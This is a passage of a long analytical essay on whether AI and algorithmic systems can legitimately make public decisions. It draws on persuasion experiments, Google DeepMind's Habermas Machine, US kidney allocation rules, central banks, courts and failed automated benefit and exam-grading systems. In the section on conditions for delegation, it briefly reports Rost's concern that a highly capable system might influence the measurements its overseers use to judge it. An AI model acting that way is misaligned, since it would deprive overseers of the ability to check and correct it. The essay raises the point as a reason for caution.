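A vote is supposed to give the public a chance to find out whether the decider is right. A persuader who would win either way removes that chance, because a mistaken decider with the same system would get the same majority. An instrumentalist could answer that this doesn't matter if the decider is right, because people end up believing something true. But even then, the public couldn't tell from the vote that the decider was right.

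One remedy is to give opponents an equally good system, so that the two advantages roughly cancel and the merits of the case count for more. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could still tilt the contest by deciding which positions people can use the models to argue for. Residents might also struggle to follow dozens of claims from each system. A city could limit the length and speed of replies, which removed the AI advantage in the experiments. People then felt they had learned less, but that feeling is a poor guide to how much they learned, because false claims made people feel they had learned a lot as often as true ones did.

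Waiting is a simpler protection. Boston's School Committee voted in December on school hours that would have begun the following September. If an AI system had persuaded parents shortly before the vote, the experiments suggest that most of the effect would have faded by the first day of school, leaving families with hours they no longer supported. A city could ask again after a few months in which people had heard the other side, and treat only the later answer as consent. The follow-up survey doesn't show whether people forgot the arguments or found better ones, but either would be a reason not to bind them to their first answer.

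### A machine that looks for common ground

A system could also start from what people already think, without arguing for a position. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built such a system, the Habermas Machine, at Google DeepMind and describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants, usually in groups of five, privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the software combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election. Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves, write criticisms of the winner, and rank a set of revised statements.

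The researchers tested the machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups of six, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over mediators who had training but were not professionals.

Group members also moved closer to agreement. The majority's lead over the minority on an issue grew by about eight percentage points after people used the machine, but did not change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. The shift may be due more to mediation than to AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar movement whenever the human mediator's statement won.

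The machine's statements still included minority views. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and a text analysis gave its opinions a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human ones in how well they included the minority position.

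Critics think the machine does less than its name implies. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that it gives people a secondary role in deliberation. Participants write, rank and criticise, but they never answer one another. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a generator of consensus produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he objects that Habermas did not want people to organise deliberation around the goal of consensus. The machine's builders partly anticipated this objection. They suggest that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a disagreement, rather than because they share every view in it.

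Some of the same researchers reviewed the machine's prospects in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the original design ignored how well informed people were, so badly informed opinions could produce a badly informed statement. The ranking model might also predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would be like giving them a confusing ballot. And nobody could easily check whether a statement combined a thousand opinions. They propose working in stages, with 100 tables of ten residents, then ten clusters of ten tables, then everyone, so that residents could inspect the statement at each level, and they call for tests of this in real settings.

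If officials treated an endorsed statement as a decision, its exact wording would matter a great deal. Participants might have accepted "start times should be fair to all families" without accepting any particular timetable. Agreement on fairness settles very little, because both sides in Boston wanted it.

### Agreement and better reasoning

The persuasion experiments measured how far people's views shifted and how much they donated. The Habermas Machine trials measured which statements people preferred and whether group members ended up on the same side of an issue. All of these measures can rise without anyone reasoning better. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75% after participants used the machine. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, so its members may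 have thought harder about prisons or may only have shifted towards an appealing statement.

An AI assistant can also improve a discussion without producing agreement, so a city that judged it by agreement alone could wrongly call it a failure. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to word messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy.

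The Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies, comes closer to measuring reasoning. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "young children need a settled routine", and rank the available policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, each as a correlation between −1 and 1. The index is

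1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations).

Suppose two parents see the considerations very differently, with a correlation of 0.1, but rank the timetables almost identically, with a correlation of 0.9. The gap is 0.8, so they score −0.6. Two other parents disagree about both, with correlations of −0.5 and −0.6. Their gap is 0.1, so they score 0.8. The second pair will vote against each other, but each could explain the other's vote. People therefore score well on the index for understanding what they disagree about, and agreement alone doesn't raise their score. A high score doesn't show that anyone is right, since two people who share a false belief about sleep could score very well.

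Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, applied the index to groups made up entirely of AI agents. The results matter because a decider might be tempted to simulate public discussion and present the outcome as what people would have agreed to. Across 1,980 discussions on 12 topics that real assemblies had considered, the agents argued about as respectfully and thoroughly as people do, but their scores on the index rose only slightly, and mostly on practical rather than ethical questions. The agents began with about a third of the diversity of a human assembly, and their views drifted apart during discussion, whereas people's views usually move closer together. Telling the agents to play different characters did not fix this.

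Flechtner concludes that language models can support human reasoning about contested values but should not deliberate in people's place. Flechtner also counts the Habermas Machine among the systems that people trust more than the evidence warrants. The index results come from agents talking to each other, so they don't show that people reason badly when a machine mediates between them. Testing that would require giving human participants the same questionnaire before and after they used the machine.

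### Whether people accept AI in public decisions

Even if persuading the public about each decision is slow, officials may not be able to count on people accepting AI as the decider instead. In a 2020 experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 572 people in Germany judged different ways of making decisions in the European Union. They tended to see an AI system that decided by itself as illegitimate. When politicians and an AI system decided together, people rated the process and its results about as highly as when politicians decided alone, though they saw politicians deciding alone as the most open to citizens' participation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reads the study as showing that AI gains legitimacy when it supports human decisions and loses it when it replaces them.

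The review also describes a survey of 142 countries in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. Executives are more likely than workers to choose such a system and less likely to live with its decisions. Both studies date from 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, so the exact levels of support they found are probably out of date.

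Later experiments suggest that people can object even when AI only helps. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,850 people in Germany read about public discussions where either AI or human staff would do supporting tasks. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials knew that an algorithm had written the statements and often preferred them anyway, but they had already chosen to join.

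Approval of an AI system's performance can also hide unease about its power. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gave 1,201 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of governments using AI, and measured trust and loss of control separately. Learning that AI made the government more efficient increased people's trust but reduced their sense of control. A survey that measured only trust would have missed this loss of control, which republicans consider the most important complaint.

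People's acceptance of a decision they dislike may depend on what they know about one another. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 181 participants a visual display of other people's experiences and beliefs about an issue. All participants then faced decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust. The experiment was small, and it does not support letting AI decide alone, because AI only helped to ground the decisions in what people had said.

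It does help show why perceived legitimacy can't prove legitimacy. The display changed how people saw the outcome but gave them no more power over it. If the experiences were real, people learned something relevant, that the decision mattered to others for understandable reasons, but the ratings might have risen just as much if someone had invented them. People can also accept a decider out of habit or because they don't know they have an alternative, as a slave with a kindly master might.

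Public rejection does not prove that a decision is illegitimate either. Many white Americans regarded court-ordered school desegregation as an abuse of power, but that belief did not give them a right to segregated schools. Estlund therefore asks what qualified people could accept rather than what everybody does accept.

Public opinion still matters as evidence. Parents who reject a timetable may know about a bus stop that the planners overlooked, and people who say they have no control over a system are often describing it accurately. An instrumentalist will add that people evade rules they consider illegitimate, so the rules do less good. But these signals are useful only if people form their opinions independently of the decision-maker. If officials used a highly persuasive AI system to convince residents that it should set school hours, 80% approval in a later survey would mostly reflect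 the system's persuasiveness.

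## Binding decisions that the public has authorised

People can also settle who will decide before anyone knows whom the decisions will disappoint. When software ranks patients for a donated kidney, nobody asks a patient to agree to her place on the list or tries to persuade her that it is right. The ranking binds her because Congress set up a national matching system, a board that includes patients approved the rules, and public bodies can change them. Democracies give similar power to central banks, courts and, in a crisis, executives. These bodies sometimes make decisions that most people dislike at the time, so they are the closest precedents for an automated decider.

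### Who should get a kidney

In a talk for Data & Society, the researcher David Robinson traces the problem to around 1960, when Belding Scribner, a doctor in Washington State, invented a Teflon shunt that made long-term dialysis possible. Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Scribner had four machines and far more patients than he could treat. Doctors decided which patients were medically eligible, and a committee of lay people chose among those patients. The committee seems to have favoured men with incomes and families to support, and the public thought its methods too ad hoc. Robinson still finds something honest in the arrangement, because it left the moral choice to the community and not only to doctors.

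In the early 1980s a new drug, cyclosporine, made it practical to transplant kidneys between strangers. Congress responded in 1984 with a law requiring a national computer system to match organs to patients. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the matching rules. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit, has run the system under a federal contract. Patients, donors and their relatives must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the rules. Federal regulations require the network to be equitable, make the best use of organs and avoid futile transplants, but do not set how much each aim should count.

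Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys between 2004 and 2014. The old rules ranked patients mainly by how long they had waited. Kidneys that could have lasted for decades often went to people with few years to live, while young people received worn kidneys and later needed another transplant. Stanford HAI quotes Robinson as calling this waste "a moral and legal problem".

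### Ranking patients by life-years

The network's kidney committee looked for a way to favour the patients who would benefit most, and measured benefit in *life years from transplant*, or LYFT. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) defines LYFT as how much longer a patient can expect to live with a particular kidney than on dialysis. A 55-year-old with diabetes might expect 7.6 years with a transplant and 4 without, a gain of 3.6 years. The committee counted each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a lower quality of life on it. If the new kidney lasted all 7.6 years, the adjusted gain would be 7.6 − (0.8 × 4), or 4.4.

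In February 2007, several hundred people met at a Dallas hotel to discuss the idea of ranking transplant candidates by life-years. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, was the first speaker without a medical degree or a PhD. He had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, and he argued that ranking people by life-years alone would penalise him for looking after himself so well that he needed a kidney only late in life. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty. A simulation that Robinson describes showed that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would triple, while the share for people over 50 would fall by about half. According to Robinson, the committee dropped the plan to rank by life-years alone after the Dallas meeting.

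The version it published in 2008 balanced life-years against time already spent on dialysis:

Score = 0.8 × LYFT × (1 − DPI) + DT × (0.8 × DPI + 0.2) + 0.04 × CPRA

DT is the patient's years on dialysis. DPI rates the donor's kidney from 0 (likely to last longest) to 1 (likely to fail soonest). CPRA is roughly the percentage of donors whose kidneys the patient's immune system would reject, so the last term helps people who are hard to match.

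Suppose a young patient would gain 10 years from a transplant and has been on dialysis for one, while an older patient would gain 3.6 years and has been on dialysis for eight. Neither is hard to match. For the best kidney (DPI 0), the young patient scores 8.2 and the older one about 4.5. For the worst (DPI 1), the young patient scores 1 and the older one 8. If each patient's expected gain is the same for every kidney, their order changes at a DPI of about 0.35. For the best kidneys, a year of expected benefit counted four times as much as a year spent on dialysis. The committee could not establish from survival data that four was the right ratio.

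The committee expected the scheme to add 3,402 life-years in its first year, compared with what the old rules would have achieved. But it would also have changed who received kidneys:

| Recipients | Share under the old rules | Projected share under the 2008 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| Aged 50–64 | 37.8% | 29.5% |
| Aged 65 and over | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| African American | 32.5% | 37.7% |
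| White, non-Hispanic | 47.4% | 41.1% |

The committee chose this scheme partly because its projected increase for racial and ethnic minorities was the largest of any scheme it had considered. Black Americans suffer kidney failure at about three times the rate of white Americans, so the scheme looked racially fairer than the old rules, even though it looked unfair to older people.

Maximising life-years doesn't always favour the young. The British formula for allocating donated livers is also meant to favour the patient whose life expectancy a transplant would increase most. But AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* cites a liver specialist, quoted in the Financial Times, who said that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The American committee had noticed one way this can happen.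 Its model favoured patients with poor prospects on the waiting list when it counted benefits over only a short period, and those with more years ahead of them when the period was longer. This seemingly technical choice of period helps to decide which generation gets the organs.

### The compromise

OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, published for comment in 2012, explains why the committee abandoned its earlier ideas. Under LYFT, a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and transplant centres feared they could not keep everyone's medical tests up to date. The committee then considered giving priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. This was much simpler, but people warned that it might break the law against age discrimination, and the committee dropped it after taking legal advice. The committee also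 abandoned the idea of dividing patients and kidneys into five matching bands, because it would have made some patients wait much longer than others.

After more than 50 simulations, the committee decided to match the best fifth of kidneys by expected survival and to allocate the rest mainly by waiting time. The rules took effect on 4 December 2014 and depend on two scores.

The *kidney donor profile index* (KDPI) estimates how long a kidney will last, and a lower percentage means it is expected to last longer. In the 2012 proposal, the score used the donor's age, height, weight, ethnicity, medical history, cause of death and kidney function. The network has since removed race and hepatitis C. *Estimated post-transplant survival* (EPTS) uses an adult patient's age, diabetes status, any previous transplant and time on dialysis. The 20% of adults with the longest expected survival get priority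 for kidneys with a KDPI of 20% or less.

Patients also earn one point for each year of waiting, up to two for a close tissue match, and extra points if they are hard to match or once donated an organ themselves. Consider three adults near the donor's hospital who could all accept the same kidney:

| Patient | In the top 20% for expected survival? | Years waiting | Tissue-match points | Total points |
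|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 30 | Yes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Carla, 36 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben, 58, with diabetes | No | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the kidney's KDPI is 15%, the software first checks a few groups with special priority, such as the patients who are hardest to match and local children. Local adults in the top 20% come next, so the offer goes to Carla, then Ana, then Ben. Points rank patients only within a category, so Ben's eight years of waiting cannot put him ahead of Carla. If the KDPI is 50%, all three are in the same category and Ben comes first.

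The ranking does not force anyone to have a transplant. NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved* notes that many patients, on their doctors' advice, refuse a kidney in the hope of a better one. The software's decision mainly binds patients further down the list, who must wait to see whether the patient at the top refuses.

### What the debate cost and what it secured

The 2012 proposal's estimate of 8,380 additional life-years a year and the 2008 scheme's 3,402 probably measure different things, so the higher figure may not mean that the 2012 compromise was better. A UNOS board paper (2013) gives simulated results for three sets of rules. For two of them, presumably the new rules and the old ones, multiplying the number of recipients by their average lifespan after transplant gives totals that differ by almost exactly 8,380 (11,113 × 12.41 − 11,323 × 11.44). The 8,380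 would then include years that the recipients would have lived on dialysis anyway, whereas the 3,402 excludes them.

The same calculation with each recipient's extra years over dialysis gives a like-for-like comparison:

| Projected annual gain over the old rules | 2008 scheme | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| All years lived after transplant | 10,268 | about 8,380 |
| Only years beyond those expected on dialysis | 3,402 | about 1,640 |

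By the second measure, the compromise gave up around half of the projected gain, which is nearly 1,800 life-years each year, or a little under two months per transplant. The estimate is rough because the simulations used different groups of patients and the board paper gives only averages.

The delay may have lost more life-years than the compromise did. If the 2008 scheme could have started at the end of 2010, it would have added about 13,600 life-years in the four years before the compromise began, which is more than seven years of the gap between the two schemes. Some of this loss was probably avoidable, because the 2008 document already proposed counting a patient's waiting time from her first day of dialysis, and the network could have made that change while the debate about life-years continued.

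In return, older patients kept much more of their chance of a transplant, and the network avoided rules that might have been illegal. The change to waiting time helped people with poor access to health care, who had often joined the list late and received no credit for earlier years on dialysis. Robinson reports that the racial gap in monthly chances of a transplant narrowed greatly after 2014.

An instrumentalist could still say that 1,800 life-years a year was too much to give up. The debate didn't prove her wrong, but it did show the people who made that choice how much would be lost. Grawe also gave a reason, not found in any survival curve, for thinking that patients who would gain fewer years might have an equally good claim.

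After ten years of participation, the process had still missed one of the largest sources of unfairness. Organs went first to patients in the donor's local zone, and the zones had arbitrary borders. The median wait for a kidney was more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others. Robinson read thousands of pages from the debate and found hardly any discussion of this. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey might go to someone further away. In less than a week, Robinson says, the lawsuit forced the network to replace the zones with circles around donor hospitals. The network later adopted circles for kidneys too.

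Patients have also challenged how people qualify for the list. Hospitals had used an estimate of kidney function that included a patient's race. It made many Black patients look healthier than they were, so those patients began to earn waiting time later. According to OPTN (2022), the board voted unanimously to correct the waiting times of those affected. Some patients want more, and Riley (2026), in *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*, reports on a proposed class action against UNOS, which replied that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the estimate.

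### A formula on hold

Under the present rules, a patient just outside the top 20% for expected survival gets no special priority for the best kidneys, even if she differs very little from someone just inside. The network has been working on *continuous distribution*, which would replace the categories with a single score for each patient. The score would combine medical urgency, expected outcomes, biological barriers to a match, access for groups such as children, and the difficulty of getting the kidney to the patient. SRTR, the separate registry that analyses the system's results, was asked to simulate the effects of different weights (SRTR, 2022).

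The federal agency that oversees the network stopped this work in July 2025. According to the kidney committee's minutes (OPTN, 2025), organisations that place organs had been skipping patients on the list, and the agency wanted the network to deal with that before writing new rules. One committee member objected that the network could do both at once and that continuous distribution would ease the problem. The pause was still in force that November, and the OPTN (2026) board still had the skipping of patients on its agenda in April 2026. The 2014 rules still apply. Roughly 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney, according to Mintz's *HHS's Kidney Care Plan Puts Hospitals In The Spotlight* (2026).

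Skipping patients to place a kidney before it deteriorates is a small override of the order that the public process approved. Here the software follows the public's rules more reliably than the people who use it. The person who skips patients may have a good reason, since the kidney could save a life instead of going to waste. But the skipped patients lose their turn because of a judgement that no board approved, and they may never find out.

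### Seats in Congress

A standing formula can also be used to settle a question when elected representatives cannot agree. The US Constitution requires Congress to redistribute the seats in the House of Representatives among the states after each ten-year census. The 1920 census found for the first time that most Americans lived in towns and cities. Rural members stood to lose seats, and for the rest of the decade Congress failed to agree on a new distribution. In 1929 it passed a law under which a formula would distribute the seats after every future census unless Congress chose otherwise.

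Under the version in use since 1941, every state gets one seat. The other 385 go one at a time to whichever state has the highest value of P ÷ √(n(n + 1)), where P is its population and n is the number of seats it already has. A state with 10 million people and 12 seats has a value of about 0.80 million. A state with 1.5 million people and one seat has a value of about 1.06 million, so it gets another seat before the larger state does.

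This formula is far easier to defend than the kidney score. It predicts nothing, anyone with a calculator can check it, and Congress can replace it by an ordinary law. But the choice of formula was not neutral. In 1941 the main alternative would have given one seat to Michigan instead of Arkansas, and Democrats, who dominated Arkansas, mostly voted for the formula that helped them. The lasting benefit was that after 1929, disagreement in Congress no longer kept an old allocation of seats in place, whereas disagreement in Boston left the 1990 school hours unchanged.

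### Central banks

Central banks can set interest rates that voters and governments oppose. The usual argument for their independence is that politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election, which brings a short boom and later inflation. If businesses and workers expect this, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the boom. A government can therefore do better by giving the decision to someone who isn't seeking re-election.

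That is an argument from better outcomes, and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks it is not enough. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he sets conditions that a legislature should meet before it hands a decision to an independent agency. Among the most important are these:

- the legislature can state the aim clearly enough to tell whether the agency has achieved it;
- the public's preferences about that aim are fairly stable;
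- politicians would find it hard to keep their own promises about it;
- there are experts outside the agency who can judge its methods;
- the agency won't have to make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

He also wants the legislature to set out the agency's powers and procedures, oversee its work and say in advance what will happen in an emergency.

In Britain, for example, the government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. Members of Parliament question the committee in public. In extreme circumstances the government can take control of interest rates for a limited time if Parliament approves, and Parliament can always repeal the law that made the Bank independent.

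When the Bank raises rates against the public's wishes, it overrides what people want now but carries out a decision that their representatives made earlier and have chosen not to reverse. This makes its power much easier to justify than that of a planner who claims to know best. But the use of that power is not always neutral. Higher rates hurt people with large mortgages and help people with savings, so even central banks meet Tucker's last condition only roughly.

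Tucker's conditions separate the two halves of the Boston project quite well. Finding the cheapest routes for a fixed timetable has a clear aim, and outside experts can check the result. Choosing the timetable means deciding which families will lose an afternoon or a job, so on his view elected representatives should keep that decision. For the same reason, the choice between life-years and fairness in kidney allocation belongs with them, or at least with a body that represents the people affected. Software can then apply whatever rule they choose.

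### Courts that strike down laws

Constitutional courts are a harder case because they decide the kind of question that Tucker would keep away from independent agencies. A few judges can strike down a law that elected representatives passed, based on how they interpret values such as equality and free speech.

Ronald Dworkin defended the power of courts to strike down laws in *Freedom's Law* (1996). He defined democracy as government in which public institutions treat every member of the community with equal concern and respect, rather than simply as majority rule. A law that a majority uses to silence a minority therefore damages democracy, and democracy loses nothing when a court is right to strike it down.

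Waldron replied most fully in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He imagines a society with fair elections, a working legislature, competent courts, and citizens who care about rights but honestly disagree about what those rights require. He doubts that judges in such a society would reach better answers than legislators. Judges also settle their own disagreements by voting, so the question is who should get a vote. He argues that giving judges the last word denies citizens an equal say on matters they are entitled to decide. He thinks something is lost even if the judges are right, as it would be if a dictator imposed an excellent electoral law.

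Dworkin's defence justifies the court only when the court is right, and citizens may still disagree about whether it is. Waldron's argument is more convincing for the society he describes, and he limits it to that society. If a minority cannot vote, or the majority doesn't care about the minority's rights, a legislature has much less claim to the last word. The dispute over organ zones suggests a further exception. The network followed an open and careful process but did not seriously consider the zones' borders until a court became involved.

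Some countries take a middle course. In Canada, the legislature can keep a law in force for five years at a time even if it conflicts with certain constitutional rights, but it must say openly that it is doing so. A court's ruling therefore stands unless elected representatives take public responsibility for setting it aside. An automated system's decision could likewise take effect unless a named public body rejected it and gave reasons. That would suit Waldron better than giving the system the last word, but it would work only if the public body had the time and knowledge to reject a decision.

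Courts also cannot start cases, must hear both sides, and usually publish their reasons. An AI system that read every new law and cancelled the ones it judged unjust would have far more power than a constitutional court, even if it applied the same principles and made fewer mistakes.

### Emergency powers

Emergencies give the strongest reason to act before a public process has finished, and the Roman Republic had an office for them. As Rost describes it, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for no more than six months. He had to preserve the constitution unchanged. In 458 BC Cincinnatus became dictator, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once.

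The arrangement worked until ambitious men stopped expecting to be punished or disgraced for keeping the power too long. Sulla took the office in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The philosopher Giorgio Agamben has argued that emergency powers became a normal way of governing during the twentieth century. Rost also draws on the political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who see a flaw in the design because the means of granting such powers are usually stronger than the means of ending them.

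An expiry date forces somebody to make a decision, but renewal can become a formality when the decision-maker loses nothing by renewing. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

The organ network has used its own emergency powers. Lungs already have a continuous score, and in early 2026 the OPTN (2026) board began to implement an emergency change to it to make lungs easier to place and reduce the skipping of patients. Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups objected that the skipping had largely resolved itself. They also warned that giving more points for easy travel, and fewer for blood type and short stature, would cause more deaths among patients who are hard to match. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees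 the network, later announced a public comment period on changes to the lung policy, open until 3 July.

The network may sometimes need to act first and consult later, as in the famine example. But people who comment on a rule already in force have to argue for changing it, and those it has harmed may die before they can comment. An emergency rule should therefore expire unless the board votes for it again after hearing objections.

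### Whether the conditions carry over

When these institutions are legitimate, the reasons are broadly similar. Somebody with public authority gave them their power beforehand. That power covers a limited area, people can usually tell whether the institution is doing its job, others can review its decisions, and the public can take the power back. No institution meets all of these conditions perfectly.

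| Condition | Kidney rules | Central bank | Constitutional court | Roman dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Law and board vote | Law | Constitution | Appointment for one crisis |
| Narrow mandate | Order of offers | Mainly inflation | Cases that people bring | Ending the crisis |
| Measurable aim | Partly | Largely | No | Often |
| Review | Separate registry, courts | Public hearings | Published reasons | Little until he left office |
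| Revocability | New rules | New law | Amendment, often difficult | Six-month limit |

A legislature can authorise software as easily as it can authorise a central bank, but it is hard to know what it has authorised. The kidney rules stay the same until the board votes to change them, whereas a company that runs an AI model may update it every few weeks. A model approved in January may therefore behave differently by June. Authorisation should cover a particular version, or at least set limits and tests that every later version has to meet.

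A narrow mandate suits simple software well, since the program that ranks kidney patients cannot set interest rates. An AI agent like the one in the school bus example is narrow only if something outside it restricts what it can do. Even a strictly limited program can have wide effects. The kidney software ranks only the people on the list, so it does nothing for those who were never referred, yet officials can easily treat its ranking as all that fairness requires.

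A measurable aim makes it possible to catch a bad decider, human or automated, but only if someone else does the measuring. A statistics office calculates inflation, so a central bank can't hide a failure by changing the figures. Rost points out that a system far more capable than its overseers might influence the measurements they use to judge it. They would then need to know whether the measure still captured what they cared about, and the system might be their only way to find out. This is mostly a reason to keep measurement separate from the software that cities and hospitals use now, but it may be a reason not to delegate to a much more capable system at all.

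Automation's greatest advantage is that it makes decisions easier to review. The kidney committee could run dozens of possible rules on the same patients and see who would gain and lose before anybody received an organ. Nobody can test in the same way how a central banker would decide with slightly different values. This advantage depends on access to the system and its data, and an agent that learns from its own actions is much harder to replay than a fixed formula. Review also needs a person who must answer for the result. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that some decisions belong to a "non-delegable core", for which a human must remain answerable however capable the system is. It also says that failing to use a system that would clearly help people is a failure of government. The kidney rules come close to satisfying both demands, because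 software ranks the patients, a board answers for the rules and a doctor answers for accepting the organ.

The public can revoke a computer's power to decide only if someone else can take over the decision, even though a computer can be switched off and has no career to protect. If a city dismisses its planners after ten years of automated school timetables, its council will still have the legal right to cancel the system but no practical way to open the schools the next morning. The Romans could end a dictatorship because the ordinary magistrates were still there. A city that automates a decision should also keep people who can make it, and have them practise from time to time.

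The law must also settle how quickly the public can revoke the power. Central bankers' independence would achieve nothing if a government could dismiss them whenever it disliked an interest rate, but voters would lose control of monetary policy if it could never dismiss them. Most countries require new legislation to revoke the power, which gives people time to reconsider but does not stop a determined majority.

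A city could treat school hours the same way. It might authorise a system to set them for three years and let the School Committee cancel the arrangement by an ordinary vote, starting the next school year. This would give families some stability, and planners could not ignore families' concerns. But a parent who lost her job because school ended at 1:15 could not wait until the following September, so the city would also need a way to help her at once.

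## Automated public decisions that failed, and the right to contest them

Someone who needs help urgently depends on a person with the power to change an automated decision about her. Public authorities have often automated decisions without giving anyone that power. Courts, inquiries and official reports have documented the consequences in England, the United States, Australia and the Netherlands.

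England's exam regulator wanted fair grades, and two American states said they wanted to allocate home care consistently. But Australia and the Netherlands mainly wanted to recover money from people on benefits. The English and American cases come closer to testing the argument for a benevolent override, because a system built to recover money isn't presented as benefiting the people it acts on.

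### Exam grades in England

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams. The education secretary told Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have earned and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest.

As Ofqual explained in its interim report on the method (2020), its model set aside the teachers' grades except in small classes. It took the grades the school's pupils had earned in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and gave out the resulting grades in order of rank. If the model predicted that a history class of 20 would earn two As, eight Bs and ten Cs, the third pupil in the ranking got a B, even if her teacher was sure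 she would get an A. Classes of about five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools, where small classes are more common.

Schools could see the problem themselves because they knew what grades they had submitted. On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades in England, some 280,000, came out lower than the teachers' grades. Pupils could not appeal against their place in the ranking, and schools could appeal only on narrow grounds such as wrong data. Pupils protested, and on 17 August Ofqual and the government dropped the model and let everyone keep the higher of the two grades.

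Ofqual had good reason to distrust the teachers' grades, which raised the share of A-levels graded A or A* from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. That was hard on pupils who had taken exams in other years. The model probably came closer to the right share of top grades nationally. But no data about a school could show which of its pupils would have done better than its earlier ones. A pupil who lost a university place because earlier pupils had earned Cs could complain, much like a driver fined for her model of car, that she was being penalised for what other people had done.

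### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of paid help disabled people needed at home. The state then gave the decision to an algorithm. An assessor still asked the questions, but the software used the answers and diagnoses to place each recipient in a group with a set number of hours. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, the programme served 8,800 people in 2018. Younger recipients could once get up to 56 hours a week and older ones 48, but most were now limited to fewer than 40. Recipients who sued alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

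The state said the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, though the recipients pointed out that it had little evidence of this. In the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Brant Fries, a professor who worked on the assessment system, defends it as a well-researched way to share out limited care. He had advised the state to protect people already in the programme and to let staff adjust the results, but he says officials ignored him. The lawsuit also revealed a coding error that gave hundreds of people with cerebral palsy the wrong number of hours.

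In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the formula until the state adopted it properly, because the public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The state reissued the formula as an emergency rule within days. The judge suspended the rule and held the agency in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the agency had followed the procedure for emergency rules, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). These rulings protected the public's right to comment on a formula but did not settle whether a formula should make the decision.

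Stopping the algorithm also left nobody to set hours. The nurses could not go back to doing it because a federal official told Arkansas that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". By June 2018, 870 applications and 1,360 annual reassessments were waiting. The previous section recommended that cities keep people who know how to decide, but a state can do this and still be unable to use them.

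Idaho built its own software to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), an assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, such as how much help they required with eating or using the toilet. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's 2011 budget started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age, and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation.

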